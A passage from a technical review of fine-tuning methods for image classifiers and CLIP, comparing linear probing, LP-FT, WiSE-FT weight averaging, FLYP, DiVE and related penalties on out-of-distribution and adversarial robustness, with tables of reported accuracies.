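|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | other subclasses | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | other subclasses | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
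| DomainNet sketches | other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |

Without DomainNet, the average gap between fine-tuning and the probe falls from 6.9 to about 5.0 points. DomainNet is also the only dataset where fine-tuning did worse than the probe in distribution, with 84.5% against 89.4%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of around 20,000 images may be too small. Fine-tuning did worse on this dataset both in and out of distribution, which is not the trade-off that the theory describes.

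The other very large gaps, about 18 points each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, come from a single fine-tuned CLIP model. With the MoCo models, the probe led by only 2.5 to 4.6 points on the four large shifts. The size of the gap seems to depend on the pre-trained model as well as the dataset. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found that the probe's OOD lead was 4.4 points with MoCo-v2, 11.3 with a CLIP ResNet-50 and 6.1 with a larger CLIP vision transformer.

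LP-FT had the highest OOD accuracy in nine rows of the table. On Entity-30 the probe was slightly ahead, but the 90% intervals (about ±1 point) overlap, so this is a tie. LP-FT helped least on the satellite images. Outside North America it did no better than the probe, and inside North America it reached 51.8%, closer to the probe's accuracy than to fine-tuning's. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the pre-trained features were not good enough for this task.

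### Tests of the explanation

These accuracies fit the distortion theory, and overfitting from running fine-tuning too long explains little of the gap. Kumar and colleagues tested the overfitting explanation by choosing each method's settings, including fine-tuning's stopping point, on the OOD test data. Average accuracy rose to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for the probe. In the linear model, too, no stopping time makes up for the distortion. On the satellite images, however, fine-tuning did better, with 40.2% against the probe's 37.1%, though its interval of about three points either way makes this close to a tie. The probe's lead in the running example therefore depended on choosing the settings with North American images.

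They also measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17 the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The theory predicts that ID features move further, and the intervals are too narrow for chance to explain the difference. But the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID features, whereas in the linear model the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. Across five datasets, ID features moved further in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was fine-tuning on satellite images, where the average distance was 0.049 for ID and 0.056 for OOD.

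Distance is also a crude measure of distortion, since it counts harmless rotations and rescalings. A more direct test is to fit a new head on labelled OOD data after fine-tuning. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) did this at several points while fine-tuning CLIP and found that accuracy on sketches fell. The features had therefore become less useful for sketches, which is a different problem from a mismatch between unchanged OOD features and the fine-tuned head. Other measurements on CLIP suggest the opposite.

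Under LP-FT the features moved about twenty times less, by 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images. This is good evidence that the starting head controls how much the features change. Some of the reduction may come from the learning rate, because LP-FT usually worked best with a smaller one.

The better evidence that LP-FT protects robustness comes from CIFAR-10. Kumar and colleagues picked an LP-FT checkpoint and a fine-tuning checkpoint that both had 97.2% ID accuracy. On STL, LP-FT reached 90.2% and fine-tuning 81.8%, so better ID accuracy cannot explain LP-FT's advantage there.

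Other ways to limit distortion also raised OOD accuracy on Living-17 above fine-tuning's 77.7%, though none matched LP-FT's 82.6%. Fine-tuning reached 80.4% with a ten times higher learning rate for the head, and 80.0% with a penalty on moving the weights away from their pre-trained values. Freezing the pre-trained network and training a second network beside it reached 81.0% but lowered ID accuracy.

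The theory also implies that the probe should lose its lead when the features are worse. With an older MoCo-v1 model, which is about ten points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% on the Living-17 OOD set and the probe 66%. Compared with MoCo-v2, the probe lost about 16 points and fine-tuning about 7. This confirms a condition of the theory but provides little evidence about the mechanism. A probe can only use the features it gets, so almost any account of fine-tuning would predict that worse features hurt the probe more.

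CIFAR-10.1 tests the remaining condition, that the shift be large. Fine-tuning beats linear probing by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10.1, but loses to it by 2.7 points on STL. Both comparisons use the same two models trained on CIFAR-10, so only the size or kind of shift can explain the reversal.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

On close replicas such as CIFAR-10.1, a model's ID accuracy is enough to predict its OOD accuracy quite well. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a line to the results of many CIFAR-10 classifiers:

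logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.83 · logit(ID accuracy) − 0.47

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds the value on this line. Applied to the CIFAR-10 models above, the fit predicts 92.5% for fine-tuning, 82.3% for the probe and 92.9% for LP-FT on CIFAR-10.1. The measured values were 92.3%, 82.7% and 93.5%. On this shift, then, the choice of method mattered almost entirely through ID accuracy.

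Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness during fine-tuning. On both CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the effective robustness of pre-trained models rose, peaked in the middle of training and fell back to zero by the end. Networks trained from random weights never gained much. OOD accuracy kept increasing throughout, so the pre-trained models lost only their advantage over others with the same ID accuracy. The peak was higher for larger models and for larger and more varied pre-training sets. On ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects, models kept some effective robustness to the end.

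Feature distortion can't fully explain this decline. Andreassen and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, and a linear probe on CLIP had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

They also tried to keep the robustness by mixing pre-training images into the fine-tuning data. A small ResNet's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% after ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but only to 63% with the mixture. The mixture did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, so keeping most of the ImageNet accuracy was not enough to keep the model robust, at least on a shift this small. Training on harder examples raised the peak but lowered the final accuracy.

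### The optimiser

Better fine-tuning might have improved the poor result on DomainNet. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compares two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. SGD uses one learning rate for all weights. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients, so weights with consistently large gradients move less than they would under SGD.

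Over seven pre-trained models and five datasets, average OOD accuracy was 72.0% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW, while average ID accuracy differed by only 1.2 points. The cause seems to be the first layer, which turns the raw image into the network's internal numbers. In newer models this layer had much larger gradients than the others, so SGD changed it too much. When Kumar, Shen and colleagues froze the layer, which holds under 1% of the weights, SGD's OOD accuracy rose to 76.7%. Freezing it did little for AdamW, as one would expect if AdamW already limits the change. They also pre-trained the same ResNet with each optimiser, and the large first-layer gradients appeared only after pre-training with AdamW. The problem therefore comes mainly from switching optimisers between pre-training and fine-tuning.

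For one CLIP vision transformer they also ran linear probing and LP-FT. The average OOD accuracies over the five datasets were:

| Method | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| LP-FT | 75.0 | 75.7 | 77.5 |

The linear probe reached 71.5%, which was better than fine-tuning with SGD but worse than fine-tuning with AdamW, so the choice of optimiser determined which method came out ahead. Probing before fine-tuning added 7 points under SGD and nothing under AdamW. In the linear theory, a badly aligned head causes the distortion, but in these models much of the harm came from the input end of the network.

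The averages hide differences between the datasets. On DomainNet, which this study tested only on photographs, fine-tuning with SGD reached 72.8%, with a 90% interval of ±18 points over three runs. AdamW reached 89.2% and the probe 89.1%. On Living-17 the probe still beat AdamW, 86.2% to 82.8%. On satellite images, with a different split from the running example, the probe reached only 29.0%, against 40.7% for AdamW. CLIP's features probably did not suit this task, since its pre-training was not specific to satellite images and the probe was also 23 points behind in distribution.

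These findings don't transfer directly to the ten-dataset experiment, which used a ResNet-50 for DomainNet, because the older ResNets in the optimiser study did about equally well on average with either optimiser. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that a large gap between fine-tuning and linear probing is an unavoidable consequence of training every layer.

### Reruns of the comparison

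Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, repeated the comparison on three of the training sets with the same kinds of pre-trained model. On Living-17, the ranking matched the original, with OOD accuracies of 71.7% for fine-tuning, 81.2% for the probe and 82.6% for LP-FT. On DomainNet, fine-tuning again did worse than the probe on both tests, with 76.1% ID and 45.2% OOD compared with 89.1% and 80.1%.

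The CIFAR-10 results were different. Fine-tuning scored 89.6% and 85.5% on the two OOD sets, and the probe scored about 82% on both. The probe's small lead on STL in the original experiment disappeared, so gaps of two or three points in the table probably depend on details of training.

Trivedi and colleagues also compared each fine-tuned network with its pre-trained version using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 when the features differ at most by a rotation and overall scaling. LP-FT scored 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet, where it worked only with very small learning rates that kept it close to the probe. On CIFAR-10, LP-FT scored 0.79 and fine-tuning scored 0.68. Fine-tuning changed the features most there, and it did at least as well as the other methods on most measures. Preserving the features is useful when they already fit the task, and CIFAR-10,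 with its small images, may need more adaptation.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found no trade-off between accuracy and OOD robustness on DomainNet. They started with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,843 classes), fine-tuned it on one DomainNet style at a time, and tested it on the others. OOD robustness closely followed accuracy, much as Andreassen and colleagues found for close replicas.

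This result does not refute the distortion theory, because the theory's conditions probably did not hold. In the original experiment, Kumar and colleagues used CLIP for DomainNet because they considered features from ImageNet alone too weak, and they did not expect the probe to win with such features. But this dependence on feature quality limits the practical advice. On Living-17, the probe did better with MoCo-v2 features and fine-tuning did better with MoCo-v1 features, and an engineer can't easily tell in advance whether a model's features are good enough.

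### Simple cues

Even when the features are good, a classifier can rely on the wrong ones. Neural networks tend to use the simplest cue that predicts the label, such as a background or a texture, and to neglect more complex ones. This tendency is called simplicity bias. The linear theory doesn't cover it, because in that theory the training labels follow the true rule and the only problem is directions missing from the training data.

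Trivedi and colleagues tested for it with "dominoes", images that join a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit. The picture determines the label, but in training each class nearly always came with the same digit, so the digit was an easy shortcut. For the OOD test they took the pictures from STL and paired them with digits at random. This is a domain shift, since the correct rule still depends on the picture alone. Accuracy on this test was:

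| Training images with the matching digit | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.2 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 36.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 27.0 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

The fine-tuned network relied heavily on the digit, although the pre-trained features could already be used to recognise the pictures. LP-FT did best when 5% of the training images contradicted the shortcut. When few or none did, its fine-tuning stage made it slightly worse than the probe alone. Starting from a good head limits the damage but provides no evidence about which cue is right.

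LP-FT also fell short on other measures of reliability. On Living-17, it classified the most images correctly, but its predicted probabilities for OOD images were off by 12.6 points (root mean square), compared with 8.8 for the probe and 7.1 for fine-tuning. A possible cause is overconfidence from the large heads that probing produces, but Trivedi and colleagues did not test this. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was much more resistant than LP-FT to adversarial changes (tiny alterations chosen to cause mistakes), with 41.6% accuracy against 19.3%. This is surprising because fine-tuning was less accurate on ordinary images, and the advantage did not hold on Living-17, where fine-tuning was the least resistant of the three methods.

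Trivedi and colleagues then changed the probing stage so that the head would depend less on simple cues. One variant perturbs the features in the direction that most changes the prediction and penalises the change. Another perturbs them to make the probe as uncertain as possible, and a third averages several sparse probes. On the dominoes, starting from these heads improved LP-FT by at least 2 points on the random pairings. On CIFAR-10, the first variant raised LP-FT's accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, from 69.2% to 74.4%, about the same as fine-tuning. On Living-17, where ordinary LP-FT already worked well, none of the variants made a clear difference.

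## CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI pre-trained on images and their captions, had the widest gaps between fine-tuning and linear probing on the ImageNet shifts. Unlike the MoCo models, CLIP can classify images before any training on the task, so we can compare its accuracy before and after fine-tuning to see how much it lost.

### How CLIP classifies without training

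CLIP has an image encoder g and a text encoder h. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector scaled to length one. For an image x and a text t, the product g(x)·h(t) is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Pre-training makes this cosine high when the text describes the image.

Pre-training takes a batch of B images with their captions and minimises the contrastive loss:

L = −(1/2B) Σᵢ [ log( exp(g(xᵢ)·h(tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(g(xᵢ)·h(tₖ)/τ) ) + log( exp(g(xᵢ)·h(tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(g(xₖ)·h(tᵢ)/τ) ) ]

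The first fraction is the probability that the model picks image i's own caption out of the B captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it picks caption i's own image out of the B images. The temperature τ controls how strongly these probabilities depend on differences in similarity. Each caption serves as a category for one batch, so there is no fixed list of categories.

To build a zero-shot classifier, we write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and embed it with the text encoder. The classifier picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. This is a linear head on the image features, like the head v in the earlier examples, except that its weights come from the text encoder. Averaging the embeddings of several sentences per class improves accuracy. We can build a classifier for a new list of class names without any training.

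### Gains and losses on ImageNet

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned several CLIP models on ImageNet. They started from the zero-shot head and trained it together with the image encoder. For ViT-B/16, a medium-sized CLIP model, the accuracies were:

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
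| ImageNet | 68.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 | +13.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 70.9 | +9.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 70.8 | 65.6 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 46.4 | 36.7 | −13.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.9 | 46.3 | −1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 52.1 | 49.6 | −3.4 |
| Average of the five shifts | 58.1 | 57.2 | 53.8 | −4.3 |

A larger model, ViT-L/14, showed the same pattern. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, and its average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell from 73.3% to 68.6%.

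All five test sets are domain shifts, since a sketch of a lemon has the same correct label as a photograph of one. Most of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning carries over to ImageNetV2, a close replica of ImageNet, and the large losses are on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

Feature distortion cannot explain all of this loss. Linear probing leaves the features unchanged, yet it lost 6.8 points on ImageNet-R, more than half of what fine-tuning lost. That part of the loss must come from replacing a head built from text with one fitted to ImageNet's photographs. On ImageNet-A, linear probing lost only 3.4 points, compared with 13.1 for fine-tuning, so training the encoder caused most of the loss there.

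The starting head seems to matter too. In the ten-shift experiment, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP from a random head and reached only 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A, compared with 65.6% and 36.7% here. The linear probes in the two studies score within a point of each other on every shared shift, so both probably used the same CLIP model. The training settings also differed, but the gap is in the direction that the linear theory predicts.

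ImageNet accuracy predicts these losses poorly. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. The two models were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet and as much as 8 points apart on the distribution shifts. An engineer who tunes the learning rate on held-out ImageNet images could easily pick the less robust model.

### Averaging the weights

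The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose, WiSE-FT, needs no change to the training. It takes the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, including both heads, and averages them one by one:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either original. Trying another α needs no retraining. For ViT-B/16 the accuracies were:

| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Average of shifts |
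|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 47.4 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 49.6 | 53.8 |

At α = 0.5 the averaged model beats both originals on all six test sets. Its accuracy is about 7 points above the midpoint of the two originals' accuracies, which is 74.8% on ImageNet and about 56% on the shifts. Giving the fine-tuned model more weight improves both ImageNet accuracy and the average on the shifts up to α = 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.7, ImageNet accuracy rises by 2.1 points while the average on the shifts falls by 2.9, so choosing α by ImageNet accuracy reduces robustness somewhat. The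 best α is 0.7 on the near-replica ImageNetV2 but only 0.2 to 0.3 on ImageNet-R. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about future images.

Wortsman and colleagues start their explanation with the case where only the head is trained. Averaging the weights of two heads on the same features gives exactly the average of their scores. This helps if the two classifiers make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is more often right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the zero-shot head gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 6 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", and the fine-tuned head gives it 3 and 3.5. The averages are 4.5 and 2.75, so the averaged classifier picks "lemon", as the more confident head did. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores. The fine-tuned head was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot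 head was more confident on the shifted images. When the two disagreed, the averaged classifier agreed more often with the zero-shot head on every shift except ImageNetV2.

This argument doesn't cover the full network, whose output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a network that performs no better than chance. But fine-tuning seems to stay in a region where error doesn't rise along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed this on all six test sets but did not prove it, and they leave open how errors on ImageNet and on the shifts are related along the line. Averaging the outputs of the two networks gave a similar curve with twice the computation, so the explanation for the heads may partly apply to the full network.

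Fine-tuning can also move the weights out of the region where averaging them with the original weights works. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on partly masked images, and a medium value of the averaging coefficient α was then no longer close to the best choice.

### Keeping the pre-training loss

Standard fine-tuning uses the text encoder once, to build the starting head, and then drops it. FLYP, the method in *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), keeps the text encoder and continues training with the loss L. For each batch of labelled images, FLYP draws a sentence for every label, such as "a photo of a small lemon", treats each image and its sentence as a captioned pair, and updates both encoders with a gradient step on L. At test time, the fine-tuned text encoder builds the classifier from the class names,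 as in the zero-shot case.

Unlike ordinary classification training, FLYP often pushes an image away from captions identical to its own, because a batch can contain several images of one class and L treats the other images' captions as wrong answers. With two classes and a batch of 256, about 128 captions match each image, so the model can give at most about 1/128 probability to the image's own caption. The same limit holds on average when the model matches captions to images. The loss as a whole therefore can't fall below log 128 ≈ 4.9 for such a batch, although training still teaches the model to separate the two classes.

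Goyal and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-B/16, with five runs each. They used ImageNet and two tasks from WILDS: iWildCam, which involves identifying animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, and the satellite task of the running example. For ImageNet, the OOD figure is the average over the five shifts. For iWildCam, it is the macro F1 (which weights all species equally) on unseen cameras. For the satellite images, it is the accuracy in the worst-performing world region.

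| Method | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Satellite ID | Satellite OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

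FLYP beats fine-tuning by 5.4 points on the ImageNet shifts, but LP-FT does equally well there. On the two WILDS tasks, FLYP's OOD lead is within the margin of error, and its clearest gain is on cameras seen in training. FLYP alone scored 71.4% on ImageNet-R, 6 points below the zero-shot model. It works best with weight averaging. With α chosen by ImageNet accuracy, averaged FLYP reached 82.9% on ImageNet and 63.2% on the shifts, compared with 82.5% and 61.3% for averaged fine-tuning.

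The probe is much less accurate than fine-tuning on the satellite images, as it was for CLIP in the optimiser study. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is only 20%, which also suggests that its features don't suit this task.

The few-shot tests concern learning a new rule rather than robustness. PatchCamelyon asks whether a microscope image of tissue contains a tumour. The zero-shot classifier gets 56.5%, close to the 50% of guessing, so CLIP has hardly any rule for this task to preserve. Over 50 runs with 4, 16 or 32 training examples (shots), the mean accuracies were:

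| Method | 4 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 60.4 | 64.4 | 67.0 |
| LP-FT | 62.7 | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.1 | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| FLYP | 66.9 | 74.5 | 76.4 |

Results at 4 shots vary by about 5 points either way for both fine-tuning and FLYP, so FLYP's 3.8-point lead is uncertain for any single small training set. Fine-tuning beat the probe at every size, and LP-FT did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Both results are expected when the task needs features that pre-training did not supply. FLYP also led on a task that requires reading a sentence in an image and judging its sentiment, with 68.0% at 32 shots against 63.6% for LP-FT.

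Goyal and colleagues think FLYP works because its loss matches pre-training exactly, and they support this by showing that several changes to the method made it worse. Replacing L with ordinary cross-entropy, while still training both encoders, lowered the ID score on iWildCam by 2 points, and freezing the text encoder lowered it by 2.5. Removing the contradictory terms for images of the same class, which might be expected to help, lowered the score on PatchCamelyon by 1.3 points. Using one sentence template instead of 80 made no difference. These tests rule out some simpler explanations but don't explain why matching the loss should help, which Goyal and colleagues call an open question.

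### Accuracy on other classes

So far every test has used ImageNet's classes. A CLIP model can also classify flowers, cars or aircraft from their names, and fine-tuning on ImageNet can greatly reduce this ability even if the model stays accurate on sketches. In *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on ten such datasets with no further training. Standard fine-tuning reduced average accuracy from 66.0% to 35.7%. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 16.0% on flowers and from 64.7% to 10.8% on car models, but by only 9 points on pet breeds, perhaps because ImageNet includes many breeds of dog.

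This loss, which some researchers call concept forgetting, differs from the loss on ImageNet-Sketch. It occurs under a skill shift, because a list of classes different from ImageNet's changes the rule that maps images to labels. The model learned this skill in pre-training, and the test measures how much of it remains. If we count the class names as part of the input, like the instructions to a language model, then one rule ("does this text describe this image?") covers every dataset and only the inputs change.

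Standard fine-tuning probably does so badly here because it changes the image encoder but not the text encoder. The text embeddings for 102 kinds of flower still fit the old image features, and nothing in the training keeps the new features aligned with them. But training both encoders is not enough, since FLYP does this and kept 49.5% on the ten datasets, slightly less than the 51.0% of LP-FT.

Suzuki and colleagues' own method, DiVE, adds a constraint to FLYP. It uses a reference set of 3 million captioned web images and records how far fine-tuning has moved each embedding:

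u(x) = g_new(x) − g_old(x) and v(t) = h_new(t) − h_old(t)

It then penalises differences among these movements, with one term for each embedding's distance from their running average m and another for the distance between an image's movement and its caption's:

L_DiVE = L + λ · mean( ‖u(x) − m‖² + ‖v(t) − m‖² + ‖u(x) − v(t)‖² )

where λ = 1,000. All embeddings may move, but they should move together, so that their relative positions stay the same.

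If fine-tuning moved every image's embedding by exactly the same vector m, the gap between the scores of classes a and b would change from g(x)·(h_a − h_b) to (g(x) + m)·(h_a − h_b). The change, m·(h_a − h_b), is the same for every image, so fine-tuning could only make the model favour some classes over others regardless of the image. DiVE's gain of 14.2 points on ImageNet must therefore come from embeddings that don't move by exactly m. The method allows this because its constraint is a penalty and applies only to the reference images.

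DiVE reached 82.5% on ImageNet, 63.2% on the five shifts and 63.7% on the ten other datasets. In the same experiments, FLYP reached 82.2%, 59.5% and 49.5%, and FLYP with weight averaging reached 82.5%, 62.3% and 57.3%. DiVE beats averaged FLYP by only about a point on the shifts but by 6 points on the other datasets. The reference images alone don't explain the larger gain, because a method that trains on the same captioned images with the ordinary contrastive loss reached 55.6% on those datasets. After fine-tuning on satellite images, DiVE kept 65.1% on the ten datasets and FLYP kept 45.1%.

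DiVE needs a large reference set for its full benefit. With 8,000 captioned images instead of 3 million, it scored 60.6% on the shifts and 55.2% on the other datasets. It also uses nearly three times as much memory as FLYP and takes about 1.6 times as long to train.

### Penalties on outputs and features

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue that a fine-tuned model should stay close to the pre-trained one as a function from inputs to outputs, whatever happens to its weights or features. They measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their outputs. Ideally the average would run over OOD images, but these are unavailable in training, so they alter each training image x at random (changing its colours or rotating it, for example) to get x̃. Their method, FRR-FT, adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss:

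L_FRR = L_CE + λ₁ · mean |f_new(x̃) − f_old(x̃)|² + λ₂ · mean KL( f_new(x) ‖ f_new(x̃) )

The first keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs on altered images close to the zero-shot outputs. The second is a KL divergence that grows when the fine-tuned model's predictions for an image and its altered copy differ.

On the shifts, FRR-FT did better than the zero-shot model for all four CLIP models that Yuan and colleagues tried, while standard fine-tuning did worse for all four. With a ResNet-50, FRR-FT reached 46.3% and the zero-shot model 43.6%. Yuan and colleagues also moved the pre-trained model by random steps of equal size in weights, features and outputs, and found that accuracy was most stable when they measured the step as a distance between functions. This is weak support for their argument, because steps of the same size don't represent the same amount of change in each space.

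Their comparison with FLYP is also unreliable. FLYP's in-distribution score on iWildCam was 32.5 in their rerun, compared with 52.2 in Goyal and colleagues' experiments.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) constrain the image features more selectively in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector r as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It computes s = TopK(W_e·r), which keeps the K largest entries of W_e·r and sets the rest to zero, and then reconstructs r as W_d·s. Many of the directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the zero-shot model's features and then freeze it.

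During fine-tuning, let Δr be the change in an image's features and Δs the change in its dictionary entries. Their method, SAE-FT, adds the penalty

λ₁ · ‖Δr − W_d·Δs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) · Σ |s_k|

where p is the size of the dictionary and the sum runs over the entries that were zero for this image in the zero-shot model. The first term discourages changes that the dictionary can't express, and the second discourages new directions. Since exactly K entries are active, the model mostly has to change the weights of the directions it already used. In one example the zero-shot model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "pirate ship" direction was stronger than the "schooner" direction, which was still active.

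All of these studies include four of the five shifts, so we can compare the methods on their average over those four. The "L2 penalty" is Morelli and colleagues' simpler alternative, which penalises ‖Δr‖². All rows are for ViT-B/16.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 59.5 |
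| Fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 54.9 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 60.5 |
| FLYP, averaged weights | 82.9 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 63.7 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 64.4 |
| FRR-FT | 83.3 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 64.6 |
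| DiVE | 82.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 54.9 | 52.9 | 64.7 |

The rows come from different studies with different tuning, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. On the shifts, no later method clearly beats WiSE-FT, the simplest method. The later methods gain about a point on ImageNet itself, and they don't require choosing α, though each requires choosing penalty strengths. On other classes, Morelli and colleagues report 87.8% for SAE-FT, 86.5% for WiSE-FT, 85.0% for FLYP and 86.7% for the zero-shot model. This is a much easier test than the ten datasets used for DiVE, because the four datasets show mostly everyday objects and animals, and standard fine-tuning lost only 3.6 points on them.

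SAE-FT and the L2 penalty perform almost equally well on ImageNet, as Morelli and colleagues acknowledge. They see the dictionary's main advantage as showing what fine-tuning changed. Their measurements also suggest that preserving the features has diminishing returns. The CKA similarity between the fine-tuned and zero-shot features was 0.40 after standard fine-tuning, 0.83 with WiSE-FT and 1.00 with the L2 penalty, but the increase from 0.83 to 1.00 hardly changed accuracy on the shifts.

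On iWildCam, where the zero-shot model is almost useless, preserving the features helped less. On unseen cameras, standard fine-tuning scored 35.6 and the L2 penalty 34.7. WiSE-FT did worse than both, with 30.8 at α = 0.5 and 33.1 at the best α. SAE-FT reached 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, and FLYP reached 36.6. Wortsman and colleagues had found that weight averaging gained 6.2 points on the same task with the larger ViT-L/14, so WiSE-FT's poor result may depend on the model. On the satellite images, SAE-FT and the L2 penalty both reached 69.2% ID and 42.8% in the worst region, slightly ahead of WiSE-FT with the best α (69.2% and 42.1%) and FLYP (68.6% and 40.1%).

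### Adversarial images

A model that is robust to sketches can still be vulnerable to adversarial images. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, then attacked them by changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. The WiSE-FT model, a ViT-B/32, got every attacked image wrong. The usual defence is to train on attacked images, but one such method, TeCoA, averaged only 38.0% accuracy on the natural shifts.

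Chopra and colleagues derive an upper bound on the model's worst error across ordinary, shifted and adversarial images. Besides the training error, the bound grows with the distance from the pre-trained weights, the curvature of the loss around the final weights, and the difference between the features of the three kinds of image. Their method, GRACE, addresses each of these quantities:

- It trains only LoRA's low-rank corrections, which keeps the weights close to the pre-trained ones.
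- During training it perturbs the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, with more freedom in layers where the loss curves more sharply. This favours solutions that small weight changes don't spoil.
- It penalises the volume spanned by three embeddings of the same image: the ordinary one, the one after an attack on the image, and the one after the weight perturbation.

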